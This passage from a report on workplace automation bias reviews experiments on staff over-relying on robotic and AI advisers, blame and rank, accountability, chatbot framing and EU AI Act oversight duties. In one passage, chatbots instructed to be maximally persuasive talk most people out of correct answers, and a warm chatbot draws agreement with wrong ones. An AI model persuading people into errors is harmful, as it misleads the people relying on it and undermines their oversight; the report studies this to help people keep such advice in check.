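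Confidence made people harder to persuade in all the experiments, but it was far from complete protection. Averaged over the groups, 42% of the students who discussed the fifth question gave up an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 17% of those who saw only a recommendation. Skilled employees as well as beginners could find a robot with a language model harder to resist than one that only announces its choice.

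Jones and colleagues also compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers in an online experiment where all participants received feedback. At the first disagreement, people gave in to the model 83% of the time and to a human 50% of the time. Later performance mattered much more for the model than for a human. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right throughout and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisers, the same difference in record changed the rate only from 45% to 51%.

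All these advisers used text, and the researchers had instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible. A working robot would normally have no such instruction, and it would be neither always right nor always wrong.

### Whether a reliable robot makes people careless

The attention model predicts more automation bias with a reliable robot, but the Darmstadt online experiment found less. "Reliable" may have had a different meaning in each, which could explain the conflict.

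Telling employees that a robot is reliable seems to have a small effect. In the aircraft task, telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching to its answer by only about 2 percentage points. Experience of an adviser's work had a larger effect in the studies by Ullrich and by Jones, in the direction the attention model predicts. But inattention may not be the reason, because Jones's students had already answered the question and then discussed it, so they had thought about it. They may have given in because the adviser's record convinced them that it knew more than they did, which would fit the ability view.

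A robot's reliability can affect employees only through the errors they notice. When Robinette and colleagues tried out different failures for the maze, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except near the exit. Others did not understand that a robot repeatedly bumping into a wall had failed. The researchers had to drop these failures because people recognised them too slowly or not at all.

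Employees can miss even obvious errors if they rarely learn how a robot's recommendations turned out. Suppose one robot is right 95% of the time and another 80%, and a supervisor learns the outcomes of only five recommendations from each. She has a 77% chance of seeing no errors from the better robot and a 33% chance of seeing none from the worse one. About a third of supervisors with the worse robot would think it had a perfect record.

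It is unclear from the Darmstadt abstracts whether participants saw the robot's errors or only read a description of its reliability. If they never learned when the robot was wrong, the closest comparison is with Jones's students who received no feedback. Those students were slightly less likely to follow the adviser with the better record, as in Darmstadt, but the difference was not significant.

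Studies could also disagree because they measure automation bias differently. For example, an employee might accept 3 of the 5 errors that one robot makes in 100 recommendations, and 6 of the 30 that a less reliable robot makes. Her over-reliance rate (the share of errors she accepts) is 60% with the reliable robot and 20% with the unreliable one, so by that measure reliability strengthens the bias. But she makes half as many bad decisions with the reliable robot, so a researcher who counted those would conclude that reliability weakens it. The number of bad decisions usually matters more to an employer, unless a single one could be catastrophic.

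Employees can know a robot's overall accuracy without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. The students in *Sense and Sensibility* received no feedback, yet they estimated afterwards that the robot had been right about 78% of the time, close to the true 75%. Even so, when they initially disagreed with one of its wrong answers, they usually adopted it.

An experiment could settle much of this by separately varying what employees hear about a robot's accuracy, how accurate it actually is, and whether they learn the outcome of each decision. Everyone would then receive the same wrong recommendations at the end, so that the reliable robot would not look better merely because it had made fewer errors.

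### Showing people the failures first

If employees over-rely on a robot because they have never seen it fail, a company could show them its failures during training. The experiments with robots give only modest evidence that this would help. The failed demonstration of the pet-feeding robot lowered trust at first but did not clearly change what people did, and the guide robot's earlier mistakes did not stop anyone following it through the smoke. The maze participants did respond to failure, but they had just wasted time on a bad route themselves, which may teach more than watching a video.

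Jones's students also learned from failures when someone told them the right answer each time. Four such failures cut over-reliance to 21% in conversation and 6% with bare recommendations. But another of the experiments, in which the adviser's last answer was sometimes right, suggests that failures made students more sceptical of everything the adviser said. Students who had seen it fail four times were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than students who had seen it succeed, and they were worse when measured by how far their confidence moved.

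Training that shows only errors could therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance, as a general warning can. It would be more useful to show employees which kinds of cases the robot gets wrong, alongside similar cases it gets right. A supervisor who knows the robot misreads handwritten dates can check labels with handwritten dates and accept its advice on printed ones.

Researchers would need to test such training on employees who actually use the robot, and measure how much good advice the employees reject as well as how much bad advice they accept. They should also wait a few weeks before testing, because most of the distrust from the failed demonstration had gone after seven days of good service.

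## How the organisation shapes adoption and over-reliance

Training can teach a supervisor which labels the robot misreads, but the company decides whether she has to use the robot, what to call it, how many pallets she must clear in an hour and who is responsible for a wrong shipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists organisations alongside users and technical design as influences on automation bias.

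Much of the research on robots in organisations is about adoption, or what makes staff willing to work with a robot. Its findings can be a poor guide to keeping a robot's errors in check.

### What makes staff willing to work with a robot

*Human-Robot Collaboration in a Smart Industry Context* (2022), from the University of Twente, reports a study that used descriptions of imagined situations to test six possible influences on 96 people's intention to collaborate with a robot. Three had a significant effect: how much people expected the robot to improve performance, how much support they expected from the organisation, and how anxious computers made them. Trust, expected effort and social support had no significant effect, and neither did whether the company's personnel policy emphasised productivity or collaboration.

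A study of 96 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28 and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one, so trust may still matter somewhat.

High expectations of a robot make people willing to work with it, but according to the ability view, they also make people defer to it when it is wrong. A manager who wins over a reluctant team by saying the robot outperforms any human could therefore increase both adoption and over-reliance. Organisational support seems safer, because a company can provide help and training without exaggerating what the robot can do.

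In *Trusting and Working with Robots*, You and Robert (2024) report two experiments with warehouse workers, 347 in the first and 422 in the second. They studied swift trust, which people form before they have dealt with a co-worker, based on the group that person or robot seems to belong to. Workers had less swift trust in a co-worker of a different gender, and this effect was stronger when the co-worker was a robot. Differences in personality and work style reduced trust less with a robot than with a human. You and Robert attribute this to workers seeing less of a mind in a robot, so they presumably read less into its habits.

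Workers preferred the robot to a human colleague more strongly the more they trusted the robot, and less strongly the more they trusted the human. A robot might therefore be easier to introduce in a warehouse where staff distrust one another, even if its advice is no better there. Swift trust forms before the robot has advised anyone, so it cannot reflect how often the robot is right. It may matter most in the first few days, since first impressions of the pet-feeding robot had lost much of their effect on trust after a week.

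Surveys of general attitudes give mixed evidence on how willing employees are to work with robots. In *My Colleague is a Robot*, Paluch, Tuzovic and colleagues (2021) cite a YouGov poll in which most people were uneasy about collaborating with a robot and an Oracle survey in which nine out of ten workers would trust one as a co-worker. They interviewed 36 service workers aged 24 to 61 who had some experience with service robots. In their account, employees first assess what they could gain or lose from a robot, then consider how they can cope with it. They describe four types of employee: supporters, embracers, resisters and saboteurs. The interviews can show that such reactions exist but not how common they are.

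An employee who resists using the robot might be the one most likely to notice when it is wrong. If so, a company that judges the project by how often staff use the robot could wrongly see that employee as a problem.

Employees often have no say in whether they get an automated adviser. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a study of decision software in criminal justice and web journalism in which managers praised the systems' effectiveness while employees avoided using them as much as they could. The paper also cites work suggesting that people with little say accept a system's decisions without questioning them. Staff who are required to use a robot might therefore rely on it too little if they can get around it and too much if they can't. These observations come from different workplaces, so they don't establish that having no say caused either reaction.

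### Rank and blame

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) tested whether people defer more to a robot with a higher rank at work. Each of 292 students spent about 20 minutes collecting parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. Chip was a man, a robot with a face, hair and clothes, or the same robot in a metallic casing. Written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. A hidden operator controlled the robot and spoke for it, using the same script throughout.

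Chip had information about where the parts were. The task included five problems, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. The researchers noted when students failed to consult Chip about a problem on which it had more information, and converted these observations into a reliance score out of 5. A low score means students ignored a useful source, which resembles under-reliance. The score does not measure how readily they would have accepted wrong advice.

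| Robot's role | Reliance (maximum 5) | Student's sense of responsibility (1 to 7) | Credit given to the robot (1 to 7) | Blame given to the robot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |

Calling the robot a supervisor had no significant effect on reliance (p = .29) or on how responsible students felt (p = .42). The 95% confidence interval for the effect on reliance runs from a decrease of about 0.4 points to an increase of 0.1, so a large increase is unlikely on this task. However, scores were already near the maximum, which left little room for an increase.

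Students gave the robot supervisor less credit for successes (p = .01) and more blame for errors (p < .001). Hinds and colleagues compare the robot to the incompetent boss in the *Dilbert* cartoons and suggest that people may resent a supervisor who lacks the skills or authority for the job. A robot that clearly knew more than the students, or could affect their pay, might have had more influence.

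Students felt more responsible working with the metallic robot than with the humanlike one (5.02 against 4.64), and most responsible when the metallic robot was their subordinate (5.24). Hinds and colleagues therefore recommend using machine-like robots when they may be unreliable. Their recommendation assumes that people who feel more responsible also check more, which the experiment did not measure. Across all the students, feeling responsible was almost unrelated to relying on Chip (r = −.06).

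Describing a robot as autonomous can also shift blame onto it. In an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, 164 people read about workplace failures involving a human and a robot. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, claims that participants usually blamed the robot if they believed it was autonomous. The study's abstract makes the weaker claim that participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and a non-autonomous robot only slightly more than the surrounding circumstances.

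An employee who expects the robot to take the blame has less reason to check its advice. But neither experiment measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and judging somebody else's accident is different from deciding how carefully to work. The bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues also suggest the opposite, since people held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI. An employee with a robotic adviser makes the final decision, which should make it harder for her to blame the robot. Gillan points out that if people can blame a robot for errors, employers will find it harder to hold staff accountable.

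### Having to explain a decision

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone entitled to ask about them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability reduces errors in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response speed or for keeping a target centred did not reduce these errors.

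What a company asks its staff to explain may therefore matter more than whether it asks at all. A warehouse supervisor who has to justify every late shipment, but hardly ever a wrong one, could reasonably conclude that reading labels is a poor use of her time. Making her individually accountable for accuracy should also reduce social loafing.

In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias*, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, unlike what happened with the students. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking in a later analysis, so it may simply reflect that conscientious pilots do both. Perhaps making pilots accountable added little because they already answer for every flight, whereas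 students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody. A new reporting rule might achieve equally little for employees who already take their decisions seriously.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, one with students and another by Shah and Bliss (2017). Both reported that accountability improved performance. Wilkins was concerned that the earlier work had a researcher present as an authority figure, since a manager seldom stands beside an employee all day.

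In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 participants played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. It is unclear whether the expected interview or the belief that nobody was recording them caused the differences. The game also did not test whether people would accept wrong advice. Wilkins notes that researchers did not know how long the effects of accountability last, which matters to a company that expects a policy announced once to work for years.

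The effect of accountability may also depend on who asks for the explanation. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. Employees advised by a robot often do know those views. If the supervisor has to explain herself to the manager who bought the robot, she may find it easier to defend a mistake made by following it than one made by overruling it.

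In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar concern about managers who receive advice from people or algorithms. They argue that accountability can make decisions worse, because people try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that decision aids could themselves erode accountability by making users feel less like moral agents.

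### The voice in which advice arrives

A company can also choose whom an adviser seems to speak for. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) examined this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These workers support mothers and newborns, often with little training or supervision and delayed access to expert advice. The study compared four WhatsApp chatbot designs that gave identical health content. One was neutral, one described what other health workers often do, one told stories about fellow workers, and one spoke formally for the health department.

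The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, but they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the official one least, yet its bureaucratic tone made them pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger in ambiguous cases, where official guidance often conflicted with conditions on the ground. The design that would be easiest to get workers to adopt therefore also encouraged over-reliance.

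The storytelling result is similar to the earlier finding that a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. The result for the official voice is harder to interpret, because one might expect authority to discourage checking. These workers have to turn the department's rules into advice that families will accept, so they probably know from experience that official guidance doesn't always work. Employees who are used to following head office might check an official-sounding robot's advice less.

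Wadhwa and colleagues recommend changing the framing to suit the situation. A robot could chat with staff in a friendly voice and switch to a formal one when it makes an important recommendation. A company would need to test this on its own staff for more than a day, because employees might stop noticing the change once they got used to it.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, some robotic advisers will fall under legal rules on over-reliance. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The people overseeing a system must also be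 able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that role. Organisations must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

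Whether a workplace adviser counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it advises about. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring or evaluating staff, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A robot that ranks applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that only recommends which pallet to ship or which invoice to pay would not. A customer-service robot would also count if it inferred customers' emotions from their faces or voices.

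Some listed uses are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A robot can also count as high-risk if its AI is a safety component of certain regulated products.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

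Article 14 does not set a maximum over-reliance rate, and making people aware of over-reliance may not reduce it much. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong directives even though they had been warned that it could fail. An employer could therefore give staff the required training and authority, and they might still accept most of the robot's errors.

Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can only be responsible for overseeing a system if they have the skills and knowledge to question it. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines for employers and works councils and a digital tool called Vera. The tool maps who is responsible for what when a company introduces decision software, and highlights conflicts of interest and tasks that nobody is responsible for. This could prevent a company from assuming that the supervisor checks the robot while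 she assumes that the IT department does. It is unclear whether the tool also reduces automation bias.

### What a company can change

An organisation can have the employee record her own answer before the robot gives its advice. Cymek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment indirectly supports this, because hiding the first checker's verdicts prevented the drop in checking. Deciding first mainly ensures that the employee looks at the evidence. It protects less against a robot that argues, as Jones's experiments with chatbots showed.

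Employees need more time if they have to decide before seeing the robot's advice. A company that doesn't have time for this in every case could require it in a random one in ten. It could also use those cases to measure how often employees are right without the robot.

Of these measures, holding people accountable for accuracy has the most direct experimental support, although the evidence comes from students using software. A company that wants to try it should tell staff in advance that they may have to explain their decisions, in line with Lerner and Tetlock's review. It also seems sensible for someone with no stake in the robot's success to ask the questions, and to ask about decisions that followed the robot's advice as well as those that overruled it. If staff have to write an explanation only when they overrule the robot, agreeing with it becomes the quickest way to finish the job.

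Giving employees more time to check advice could plausibly reduce over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. The pathologists relied somewhat more on the AI under a countdown, but they gave in to its errors just as often without one. Adensamer and colleagues note that employers often expect faster decisions after introducing decision software, even though staff must now also assess its suggestions. Suppose a company doubles the supervisor's target from 240 pallets in an eight-hour shift to 480 because she has a robot to help her. If reading a label takes 30 seconds, checking every pallet would take half her shift. The company could set a lower target or tell her which pallets she can accept without a check.

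Logging overrides is also plausible, but a log of overrides doesn't include the wrong advice that employees accept. Suppose the robot makes 200 recommendations in a month, and 10 are wrong. The employee overrides 12 recommendations, including four of the wrong ones, so six errors are missing from the log. To find them, the company has to audit some of the 188 recommendations she accepted. A random sample of 20 would miss all six errors about half the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them about one time in ten. The company would therefore need to combine results from several months or employees.

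The log should record the employee's first answer if she gave one, the robot's recommendation, her final decision, the evidence she opened and, once known, the correct answer. With these records, the company can calculate over-reliance and under-reliance separately. But if managers treat a high number of overrides in the log as disobedience, staff will have a reason to accept advice they know is wrong.
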